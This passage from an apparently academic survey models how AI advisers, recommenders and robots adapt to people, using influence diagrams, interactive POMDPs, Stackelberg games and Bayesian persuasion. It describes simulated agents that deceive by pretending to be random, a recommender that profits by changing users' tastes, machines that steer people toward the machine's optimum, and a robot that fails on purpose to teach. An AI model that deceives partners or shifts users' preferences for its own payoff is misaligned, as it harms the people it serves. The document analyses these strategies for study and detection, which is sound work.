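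*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) connects several MAIDs, each representing one way in which a player might be reasoning. Special nodes give the probability that one player thinks another is reasoning in each of these ways. Suppose the user thinks there is a 70% chance that the adviser follows an honest script and a 30% chance that it maximises its own payoff. Even if a payoff-maximising adviser would recommend everything, a recommended product suits her with probability 0.625, so she buys. She expects to gain 0.8 on average, but she loses 2 on average if the adviser is maximising its payoff. She would stop buying recommended products only if she thought the chance of this was above 50%.

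These networks also separate a player's best response from what the player will actually do. For example, a user might buy six in ten recommended products out of habit, whatever she thinks best. The adviser then profits from recommending everything. Her best response is to buy nothing, but she actually loses 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. If she knows this about herself, she should not consult the adviser.

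Gal and Pfeffer show that any such network can be converted into an ordinary MAID, so the older diagrams can represent mistaken beliefs indirectly, but with a much larger graph. They also say that the networks don't need a common prior, although Foxabbott and colleagues describe them as assuming one. To test the approach, Gal and Pfeffer built a rock-paper-scissors player that beat the top programs from a competition without knowing their strategies in advance. This is some evidence that modelling an opponent's reasoning helps, but it comes from a game between programs, not from people taking advice.

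### Tastes that can change

The diagrams don't show how players reach an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues allow other rules for choosing policies, including ones for players who settle for a nearly optimal result, but the modeller has to supply the rule. An equilibrium may not exist if a player forgets its earlier choices and randomises independently at each decision, as a chatbot without memory might. The diagrams are also awkward for games that a player can leave early, because they include nodes for later decisions even when those decisions never arise.

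The main limitation of these diagrams for studying preference influence is that a utility node is a fixed function of its parents, so a taste that can change needs its own node. Suppose the shopping adviser can first show the user content that makes her dislike unsuitable products less, so that buying one gives her a payoff of −2 instead of −6. We add a node for her tastes, with an arrow from the adviser's choice of content and another to her payoff, and let both players see its value. With her new tastes, even a product chosen at random is worth (1/3) × 6 − (2/3) × 2 = 2/3 to her, and in every equilibrium she buys. The adviser now gets at least 4, up from at most 1, so it has an incentive to change her tastes, even though she loses 2 by her original ones.

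If the user can decide beforehand whether to look at the content, the diagram must also show whose payoff that decision serves. We would draw a present-minded user's earlier and later selves as two players with separate decision and utility nodes.

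## Interactive POMDPs: beliefs about the other's beliefs

Multi-agent influence diagrams have no nodes for beliefs, so we have to infer beliefs from behaviour. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, instead make each agent's beliefs part of what the other agent has to work out. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state but receives observations that depend on it. The agent holds a belief, a probability distribution over states, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

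An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) adds the other agent to the hidden state. For agent i reasoning at level l about agent j, the *interactive state* ranges over

IS_{i,l} = S × M_{j,l−1},

where S is the set of world states and M_{j,l−1} is the set of possible models of j. A full model of j has two parts. One is j's own beliefs, which are about the world and about models of i at level l − 2. The other is a set of fixed characteristics, such as what j wants and what j can observe, which Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, call the *persona*. The nesting ends at level 0, with an agent that does not model the other at all. The remaining elements are those of a POMDP, except that transitions and rewards depend on both agents' actions. Agent i never sees j's model and has to infer it from what j does.

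### One update by hand

Suppose a video service offers a user one documentary each evening. She may be a *fan*, who clicks because she enjoys documentaries, or a *trainer*, who clicks only to teach the service to show her less celebrity gossip. The service starts with a probability of 0.6 that she is a fan and 0.4 that she is a trainer.

A fan is at level 0 and clicks 60% of the time, whatever the service does. A trainer is at level 1 and thinks of the service as a simple program that either has or hasn't got her message. At first she gives a probability of 0.2 that it has. She clicks 90% of the time while she thinks it probably hasn't, and 10% of the time once she thinks it probably has. The service knows all this about the two types, which puts it at level 2.

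She clicks on the first evening. The weight on "fan" becomes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the weight on "trainer" becomes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the two are now equally likely.

The service then fills her front page with documentaries. A trainer thinks a program that has got the message would do this 80% of the time, and one that hasn't would do it 10% of the time. Her probability that it has got the message therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 2/3. The service chose what she saw, so it can calculate this too, and it now expects a trainer to click only 10% of the time.

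On the second evening, she doesn't click. The weights are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for a fan and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a trainer, so the probability that she is a trainer rises to about 0.69. If the service had not updated its model of the trainer's beliefs, it would still have predicted that a trainer clicks 90% of the time, and the missing click would have lowered the probability that she is a trainer to 0.20.

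In each update, the agent first weights every model of its partner by how well that model predicted the partner's action, then updates the beliefs inside each model to reflect what the partner has seen. Filling the front page also worked as an experiment, because it made the two types behave differently. A trainer could not have recognised that it was an experiment, because her model of the service includes no program that runs experiments on her.

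### Why the nesting is finite

This calculation starts from the innermost model, as does Foxabbott and colleagues' method for players with mistaken beliefs. It needs a bottom level because otherwise each agent would be simulating the other simulating it, without end. Psychological research also suggests that people reason only a few steps this way, which is one reason *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) stops at level 2.

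The drawback is that at most one of the two agents can be right about the other's level. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner is at level 1. If that is true, the partner is mistaken, because it takes the level-2 agent for a level-0 one. If both are at level 2, both are mistaken. When the levels differ, the lower-level agent cannot represent the extra reasoning its partner does.

Alon and colleagues simulate how an agent can exploit this. In their main game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. A level-0 sender either makes random offers or insists on keeping a certain amount, its threshold. A level-1 receiver tries to work out which kind of sender it faces. It rejects low offers from a threshold sender, because that sender will then offer more, but accepts anything from a random sender,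 because rejection wouldn't affect later offers.

A level-2 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which threshold senders hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce one sequence of offers as any other, so the low offers do little to change the receiver's belief that the sender is random. Depending on its threshold, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

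In a second game, one more step of reasoning reverses the advantage. Only the row player knows which of two payoff tables is in force. A level-2 row player opens with a misleading move, and a level-1 column player draws the wrong conclusion and loses. But a level-3 column player recognizes the bluff and wins 2 points a round from the row player. The row player attributes this to random error because it has no model of an opponent that could recognize the bluff.

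### Noticing deception without understanding it

A receiver that cannot model the deceiver may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues give it an alarm with two tests. The first compares the sender's offers with simulated offers from each type of sender the receiver knows about. It measures the pattern in each sequence of offers by how much a file-compression program shrinks it. The second checks whether the receiver's total earnings are in the range expected from that type. If no known type passes both tests, the receiver rejects every remaining offer. These rejections hurt both players, but a level-2 sender can foresee them and has a reason to avoid them.

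In one setting, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some generous ones to stay within the limits. The receiver did not always gain in absolute terms. Its payoff without the alarm was 0.1 a round. Against a sender with a low threshold, the best settings doubled this payoff, while others cut it by more than half. Against a sender with a high threshold, only the most lenient setting tried left the receiver better off.

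False alarms are also common. When the sender really was random, even the most lenient setting reduced the receiver's average earnings from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round, and the strictest settings almost always raised a false alarm by the end. A user who abandons a service whenever its behaviour surprises her would face the same trade-off. All these results come from simulated agents, so they don't show how well people detect such tricks.

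### Can both agents be right about each other?

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely and best-respond to their beliefs about one another's strategies. The players learn to predict one another, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, if each player's starting beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give a positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do.

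This is hard to guarantee because each player's best response depends on its beliefs, and the other player's beliefs must already allow for that best response. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small case in which it works. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they play it repeatedly and consider only strategies that cooperate until some round t (or for ever), then defect, and that defect permanently if the other player ever does. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best response. Each player's beliefs can therefore include what the other will do, but they leave out any partner who forgives a defection. Considering every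 possible strategy wouldn't solve this, because there are too many for a prior to give each a positive probability.

Larger classes are harder to handle because they can include strategies that make any definite prediction of them wrong. For example, a program could look up which of two moves it is more likely to make and then make the other one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about whether a program's probability of producing some output is above or below a given number. When the probability exactly equals the number, the oracle may answer at random. If it answers the program in the example "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the program makes each move with probability one half, and neither answer is false. With such an oracle, an agent's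 beliefs can cover environments that contain other agents just as powerful as itself.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, argue that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own solution uses a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Players with these beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game they know. If they don't know the game, they can still approach one by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and acting as if it were true.

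In principle, then, both agents can be right about each other. But the strategies are only *limit-computable*: a program can approximate them ever more closely, but no program can compute how close the approximation is. The players must also consult the same oracle, which in effect selects one consistent set of mutual beliefs for all of them, and a person and a recommender share nothing like it.

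*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even though the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. This approach seems more useful for analysing games between two copies of an AI model than games between a model and a person, because the model's and the person's choices are much weaker evidence about each other.

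### Partners that no learner can handle

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that an agent that tries to learn what works, without forming beliefs about its partner's reasoning, can fail even when the partner is willing to cooperate. Their learner knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy. Its *adaptive regret* is what the best available fixed strategy would have earned per round in the long run, given how the partner would have responded to it, minus what the learner earns. In their first example, the learner's payoffs are as follows.

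| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 until the learner plays 2, then plays 3 forever. Another plays 2 until the learner plays 1, then plays 3 forever. Against either partner, the right fixed action earns 2 a round. But the learner doesn't know which partner it has, and its first move rules out earning 2 a round against one of them. The best it can do is toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average and leaves a regret of 0.5.

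Their main theorem excludes partners who never forgive. It considers only *open-ended* partners, with whom committing to a given action always leads to the same long-run average payoff, whatever happened before. Even so, for every N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner that causes it a regret of at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

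where δ can be as small as we like. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this is close to 0.056 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. The partner can do this by demanding ever longer commitments before it settles down, so the learner never finds out what a commitment would have earned. Some ordinary learning rules also respond more and more slowly. In the game above, a partner who best-responds to the learner's average past behaviour will, after 1,000 rounds of one action, need about 1,000 rounds of the other before it switches.

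This is a worst-case result. Loftin and Oliehoek construct a different partner to defeat each algorithm, and people may not resemble any of these partners. But the result means any guarantee of cooperation must depend on an assumption about how the partner adapts.

### Training one level at a time

Reasoning levels provide one such assumption. Biswas and colleagues use them to train agents for a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Two cooks on opposite sides of a divider have 40 time steps to deliver one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe without talking. The same pair plays five episodes in a row, so each cook can learn the other's habits.

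Biswas and colleagues start with level-0 agents that follow hand-written rules and each make only one recipe. They train ten level-1 partners against these fixed agents, so that each partner learns to adapt to whichever recipe the level-0 agent makes. They then freeze the level-1 partners and train a level-2 agent against them. A neural network compresses the history of play into a set of numbers, and the level-2 agent bases its actions on these and on what it currently sees, instead of calculating nested beliefs as the video service did.

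They tested the agents with ten level-1 partners not used in training. They also applied the same regime to five existing agent designs. The table shows how often each design succeeded.

| Agent design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

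Every design did better after training with adaptive partners, and three of the others then beat NestRL's design. This suggests that training partners matter more than the design. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no training on the task and chose from a list of ready-made skills, succeeded 89% of the time. In a harder version with six recipes, where each partner could make only two, it succeeded 33% of the time and NestRL 77%. The other designs scored between 28% and 41%, but they had trained only with fixed partners.

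The level-1 agents learned to wait for their level-0 partners, committing to a recipe second in 85.5% of the episodes in which the pair got as far as plating an ingredient. The level-2 agent learned to take advantage of this by committing first, which it did in 79.6% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. In the harder version, it often picked up one ingredient and watched how its partner reacted, much as the video service learned from filling the front page. Leading is harmless when all the salads are worth the same to both cooks, but an agent trained this way with partners who cared which salad they made might also learn to steer them towards its own choice.

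Biswas and colleagues also prove a theorem about *signalling conventions*, which are arbitrary habits that work only with a partner who shares them. For example, two agents trained together might come to treat a step to the left as meaning "tomato". The theorem states that no level learns such a convention under three assumptions:

- The level-0 policies contain no signalling conventions.
- Each later agent maximises its average reward against at least two policies from the level below, all equally likely, and some single policy is a best response to every one of them.
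- The lower-level policies stay frozen while the agent trains.

The proof starts at level 0 and works upwards. If one policy is best against every partner, then any policy with the highest average payoff must also be best against every partner. Level-0 agents have no signalling convention, and a convention works only with a partner who shares it, so a level-1 agent cannot acquire one. The same argument applies to each higher level.

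The theorem depends heavily on its definition of a signalling convention, which excludes any habit that also works with even one other solution to the game. It also assumes perfect maximisation, which real training only approximates. The experimental results are still consistent with the theorem. Agents that had learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 18.75% of episodes with others. For agents trained level by level, the success rate fell by between 5 and 28 percentage points.

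Finally, 25 people each played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest of the other designs under its original training. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Results with NestRL improved over the five episodes, while those with PACE stayed flat. On a seven-point scale, participants rated NestRL's adaptiveness at 4.42 and PACE's at 2.56. The study is small, and it doesn't show that participants reasoned at level 1, since following a partner who moves first would also have worked. Participants also shared the agent's goal and earned a bonus for reaching it, whereas a user and a recommender often don't share a goal.

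### Adding wants that can change

In all these models, one agent can change what the other believes but not what it wants. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents cannot directly manipulate one another's models, and Alon and colleagues assume that a persona never changes. Even so, the I-POMDP keeps beliefs and wants separate, whereas the dynamic-reward MDP combines them in a cognitive state θ.

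To represent preference influence, we have to let the persona change too. We can add a rule P(ψ′ | ψ, a, c) for the probability that the person's current persona ψ becomes ψ′ after the AI's action a and the person's choice c. Suppose that watching the first documentary turns a trainer into a fan with probability 0.3, and that later ones have no such effect. After the first click, the service should assign probability 0.50 to "always a fan", 0.15 to "new fan" and 0.35 to "still a trainer". If she doesn't click on the second evening, these become about 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55.

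Old and new fans click equally often, so later clicks will not change the ratio between the probability that she is an old fan and the probability that she is a new one. The service may become sure that she is a fan without learning whether it made her one. To find out, it would need evidence of what she would have wanted if it had not shown her documentaries, for example from similar users to whom it showed none.

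In Alon and colleagues' analysis, an agent's action changes its partner's beliefs, which change the partner's policy, which in turn changes the agent's later reward. If personas can change, the action can also affect the partner's policy by changing what the partner wants. An AI planner that maximises its own reward will use whichever route yields more of it.

Their alarm would also need to change. It is designed for partners whose type stays fixed, so once it rules out a type, that type stays ruled out. A partner whose tastes had innocently shifted could therefore set it off.

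The person's foresight about her own tastes is harder to add. The service's model of a present-minded user has to include her forecast of her later tastes. Reasoning levels measure how many steps she takes in thinking about the service, not how well she predicts changes in herself.

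## Leader and follower: games between a person and an adapting machine

A person and a machine can adapt to each other by continually adjusting to what happens, without either forming beliefs about the other's beliefs. In the feed game, the service could lead because it could announce a policy and stick to it. When both sides adjust from moment to moment, neither announces a policy, but one may still end up leading, perhaps without knowing it.

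The best evidence comes from the game that Chasnov and colleagues designed, in which people tried to keep a bar on a screen short. The person's position h ran from −1 at the left edge of the screen to 1 at the right edge, and the machine's hidden action m could be any number. The bar showed the person's cost, c_H, and the machine had its own cost, c_M:

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

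c_M = ½m² − hm + h²

A lower cost is better for both the person and the machine. The person's cost is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when h and m are both 0, so their interests partly conflict.

### Five possible outcomes

For a fixed m, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. For a fixed h, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at the Nash equilibrium, where h = m = −0.2.

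In the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the machine best-responds to the person by copying her action, so m = h. Substituting this into her cost gives (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. If the machine leads instead, substituting her best response into its cost gives (5/18)m² + (2/45)m + 4/225, which is lowest at m = −0.08. She then responds with h = −0.16.

In a *consistent conjectural variations* equilibrium, each side has a conjecture about how much the other's action will change when its own does. Each acts optimally given its conjecture, and both conjectures are correct. Here the machine shifts by about 1.35 for each unit the person moves, and the person shifts by about −0.54 for each unit the machine moves.

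In a *reverse Stackelberg* equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's. The feed service's commitments didn't depend on what the user did. Suppose the machine commits to m = Lh. Near h = 0, the person's cost rises by 2/15 per unit of h and falls by 22/75 per unit of m. With L = 5/11 these effects cancel, so she has no reason to leave h = 0, the machine's optimum. No fixed action could achieve this, because she would choose h = 0 only if m were 0.4, which would give the machine a cost of 0.08.

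| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine-led Stackelberg | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The Nash equilibrium is the worst of the five for the person. Even the machine's optimum is better for her, so in this game she does worse with no leader than as the follower. Other cost functions would give other rankings.

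### A fast machine becomes the follower

In the first experiment, the machine moved a fraction α of the way from its current action to the person's, 60 times a second. At α = 0.003, it took almost four seconds to close half the gap. At α = 1 it copied the person immediately, and at α = 0 it stayed at −0.2. Each of the 20 participants played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α.

The machine's speed matters because people who can't see the cost function have to search by nudging the mouse and watching the bar. If the machine hardly moves while a person searches, she finds the best response to its current action. The machine then slowly adjusts, she adjusts again, and they end up at the Nash equilibrium. If the machine responds instantly, the cost she sees after each nudge already includes its response. She therefore settles at h = 0.2, as a leader who foresaw that response would,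 without having to predict it herself. Chasnov and colleagues note that speed would have made no difference if people had followed the slope of their own cost with the machine's action held fixed.

As this account predicts, people's positions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium when α was 0 and from the human-led outcome when α was 1. But a machine with α = 0 doesn't adapt, so the result at that setting shows only that people respond well to a fixed number.

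*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about slow machines. In its games, the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one, and 30 people played each version. When both controlled two numbers, people ended near the Nash equilibrium with a very slow machine, near the human-led outcome with a fast one, and about halfway between with one of moderate speed. The machine also did best at moderate speed, because its optimum in these games lies midway between those two outcomes.

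Another 30 people also saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, showing what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine's action stayed the same. The dots were accurate at each instant, but they drew people towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them. The dots didn't show how the machine would respond to a move, which the simpler display had forced people to discover. A tool that showed a user how her next click would change her feed, with everything else held fixed, could mislead her in the same way.

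Update speed also matters in *strategic classification*, the study of people who change the information a decision rule uses, such as loan applicants who tidy up their accounts before applying. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker who updates the rule slowly can drive play to the equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads, while one who updates it quickly can drive play to the equilibrium in which the applicants lead. In some simple problems both sides do better with the same leader, and the paper's empirical results favour letting the applicants lead.

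If the person and the machine adapt at similar speeds, there may be no stable leader. *Deep mechanism design* considers a planner that uses machine learning to set social or economic rules while the players learn to respond. When both learn at similar speeds, the planner keeps fitting its rules to the players' past behavior, and learning can become unstable. One remedy is to let the players adapt to each set of rules before the planner revises it, which makes the planner a slow leader.

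### Choosing a rule instead of an action

In the other two experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine responded instantly within each trial but changed how it responded between trials. It began by copying the person, so play started at the human-led outcome. Each experiment had a new group of 20 people, who played ten pairs of 20-second trials.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it. It used the same slope L in both trials of a pair but added a small constant in one, then compared the changes in h and m. When the machine copies her, theory predicts that she moves by −0.2 for each unit it moves. Given that estimate, the machine's best rule is m = 1.17h. She responds differently to the new rule, so the machine estimates again, and L rises through 1.26 and 1.30 towards 1.35, the value at which both conjectures are consistent. By the end, both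 sides' slopes were statistically indistinguishable from their predicted values. Their actions had moved in the predicted direction but still differed measurably from the predicted point.

Modelling the person made the machine worse off. In theory, the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043, while the person's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine correctly estimated how the person's action varied with its own, but it chose its rule as if that pattern were fixed, when the pattern depended on the rule.

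In the third experiment, the machine steered people to its own optimum without a model of the person. It adjusted its slope, L, only by comparing its own cost at two slightly different values of L. People had time to respond to each value during the trial, so the comparison took their adaptation into account. L fell from 1 towards 5/11, and people moved from 0.2 towards 0.

At the end, neither the actions nor the machine's cost differed significantly from the machine's optimum. This is weak evidence of an exact match, because the p-values were about 0.07 and the published test statistics are more consistent with nine observations than with the stated 20. The shift itself is better established, since it recurred when Chasnov and colleagues started the machine at m = 0, gave it nine different optima, and used non-quadratic costs.

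So a machine that adjusts its actions quickly lets the person lead, because she learns how it will respond to each of her actions. A machine that adjusts its rule slowly can take the lead back, because she adapts to each rule before the machine measures the result. A recommender can do both at once. It may react to clicks within seconds while the company spends weeks comparing two versions of the ranking rule and keeps whichever gets better metrics. This comparison closely resembles the third experiment and doesn't require the company to know what users want. A company could choose a rule for revealing information in the same way, and Bayesian persuasion studies commitments to such rules.

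A person who understood the procedure could respond to each rule with the next one in mind. The machine could then allow for that, and the two could keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. Chasnov and colleagues saw no such escalation, but their participants could not see the machine's actions.

### From assigned costs to preferences

The researchers fixed each person's cost function, so the machine changed only what people did, not their preferences. An observer could easily mistake this for preference influence. In the third experiment, someone who saw only a participant's drift from 0.2 to 0 might conclude that her tastes had changed. An observer who also saw the machine's action, m, but assumed it was fixed would still misjudge her preferences. If m stayed at 0 whatever she did, her best position would be −0.13, so her choice of 0 would suggest to this observer that she liked the right-hand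 side more than she did.

Steering of this kind could still be a first step towards influencing preferences. Suppose that after a long time at 0 the person came to like being there, so that the term (2/15)h vanished from her cost. Her best response would become h = m/3, and h = m = 0 would be a Nash equilibrium. The machine could then hold m at 0 without any special rule, and she would stay at 0. Nobody has tested this, and 20-second trials are too short to show such a change.

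The task also made steering unusually easy. Participants received constant feedback, had nothing to gain by leaving, and had no reason to suspect a second party with aims of its own. Someone choosing what to read gets much slower and noisier evidence about whether she chose well. That makes it harder both for her to find her best response and for a company to learn where a new rule will eventually lead her.

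*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) offers some evidence against the objection that these results reflect habits of movement more than the structure of the game. Pairs of people who played a motor version of the prisoner's dilemma mostly ended at the Nash equilibrium, but single players who took both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. The two conditions involved similar movements but different interests. But these tasks also gave people their goals, so they don't show how people behave when they pursue their own preferences.

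### Robots that estimate how readily people give way

Research on robots has come a little closer to studying tastes by letting people choose their own goals. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Each participant said which bottle the arm should take first, and the researchers set the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice.

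The robot's model gave each person a fixed *adaptability*, the probability that at each step she would switch to the goal the robot seemed to be pursuing. The robot had to infer this number by moving and watching her reaction. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so its estimate is the average, 0.5. If it clearly heads for its own bottle and she keeps pushing the other way, the estimate falls to 0.25, and after a second refusal to 0.17. In the experiment, the robot's bottle was worth 11 and the person's 10, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step of disagreement. About three such steps would cancel the robot's gain of 1, so it gave way to people who seemed unlikely to switch in time.

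Of the 16 people who used this robot, 12 guided it at least once to the bottle they had not chosen, and 9 did so in the last of the three trials. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed goals. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than one that always went for its own bottle, and not significantly less than the one that followed them.

It's unclear whether participants' preferences changed. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, so participants may have cared little about which went first, and they may have given way to the robot without coming to share its goal. But the trust ratings suggest that people may not object to being steered. A robot that led most of its users away from their stated choice at least once earned about as much trust as one that did what they asked.

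The design also rewards stubbornness, because a person who insists for the first few steps gets her way. Someone who understood the robot would therefore insist even if she had only a weak preference. The model leaves this out because it represents a person's adaptability as a fixed trait rather than a tactic she can choose.

In a related model, the person's reward function can change. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) treats the robot as a Stackelberg leader, which acts first in each round. The person best-responds to the payoffs as she understands them. Each robot action may teach her that action's true payoffs, so the robot can have a reason to fail on purpose.

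Suppose a safe action earns the team 4 points a round, while a better one earns 10 if the person knows how to help and 0 if she doesn't. Each failure teaches her with probability one half, and the robot can tell whether she has learned. With two rounds left, trying the better action earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while playing safe earns 8. With three rounds left, trying it earns an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 8 = 14, while playing safe earns 12, so the robot should accept a likely failure now. In an experiment with people, teams did better when the robot used this model than when it assumed the person would adopt its plan completely.

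Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the person's adaptation as a change in her reward function to match the robot's. The equations resemble a dynamic-reward MDP in which the human also acts. In the table-clearing task, though, the person and the robot shared one true payoff, so only her estimate of it changed. Applying the same equations to tastes would mean treating the robot's reward function as the truth and hers as an error to correct.

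More recent interfaces try to infer the person's goal while helping her pursue it. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot estimates the cost function behind a person's movements and adapts its help accordingly. Twenty people alternated between two minutes of wrist movements with the robot's help and one minute without. For a representative participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds, at what the paper calls an apparent Nash equilibrium. It could have settled either because the robot had found out what she was trying to do or because she had adjusted her aim to suit the help. The sample is small, though not by the standards of the field, since several of the studies that Kumar and colleagues list had ten participants or fewer.

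*A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* proposes a "law of human–machine co-adaptation" for devices that read a person's intentions from neural signals. The law concerns mutual information, a measure of how much the signals reveal about the intention. According to the law, the expected mutual information never falls under effective learning conditions, and it levels off as it approaches the limit of what the device can observe. The claim that it never falls follows largely from the condition, since few people would call learning effective if it made the signals less informative. Mutual information can rise because the device gets better at reading the person's intentions or because the person comes to form intentions that are easier for the device to read.

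## Bayesian persuasion: an AI that chooses what a rational person learns

A company can steer its users by choosing what they find out, as well as how its system responds to them. In Bayesian persuasion, an informed sender commits to a rule for revealing information, and a rational receiver who knows the rule updates her beliefs and acts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that the sender can often gain from this, even when the receiver knows that he chose the rule to suit himself.

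The sender and receiver start with the same prior μ₀, the probabilities of the possible states of the world ω, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The sender chooses a *signalling scheme* π(s | ω), which gives the probability of each message s in each state. He must follow it whatever the state is. The receiver sees the scheme and the message, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her. If two actions are equally good for her, she takes the one the sender prefers.

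### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. A prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

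The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability one half, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

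The prosecutor cannot make the judge believe whatever he likes, because her beliefs have to average to the prior. Here she ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in 40%, which averages to the prior of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, meaning that some signalling scheme can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior.

This makes the sender's problem geometric. Let v(μ) be his expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards. A scheme that splits the prior μ₀ into two beliefs earns him a payoff on the line between the corresponding points of the graph. His best possible payoff is therefore the height at μ₀ of the *concave envelope* V, the lowest concave curve that never falls below v. For the prosecutor, V(μ) = 2μ up to one half and 1 after that,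 so V(0.3) = 0.6. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v(μ₀). He does best to reveal nothing if v is concave and everything if it is convex.

### The shopping adviser with a published rule

The shopping adviser in the section on influence diagrams faces a similar problem. One product in three suits the user, who gains 6 from a suitable purchase and loses 6 from an unsuitable one. The adviser earns 6 on any sale and pays a penalty of 3 whenever it recommends an unsuitable product.

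If the adviser can commit to a rule, its best choice is to recommend every suitable product and half of the unsuitable ones. A recommended product then suits the user half the time, which is enough for her to buy it. The adviser's expected payoff is (2/3) × 6 − (1/3) × 3 = 3, and the user's is 0.

The adviser recommends the same products in the equilibrium without commitment but earns only 1, because the user ignores half of its recommendations. Once the rule is binding, she has no reason to ignore any of them.

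Under this rule, she knows for certain that the product is unsuitable when the adviser stays silent, but a recommendation leaves only an even chance that the product suits her. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is general. A receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is right, while a receiver whom the sender has persuaded is typically indifferent between the chosen action and another.

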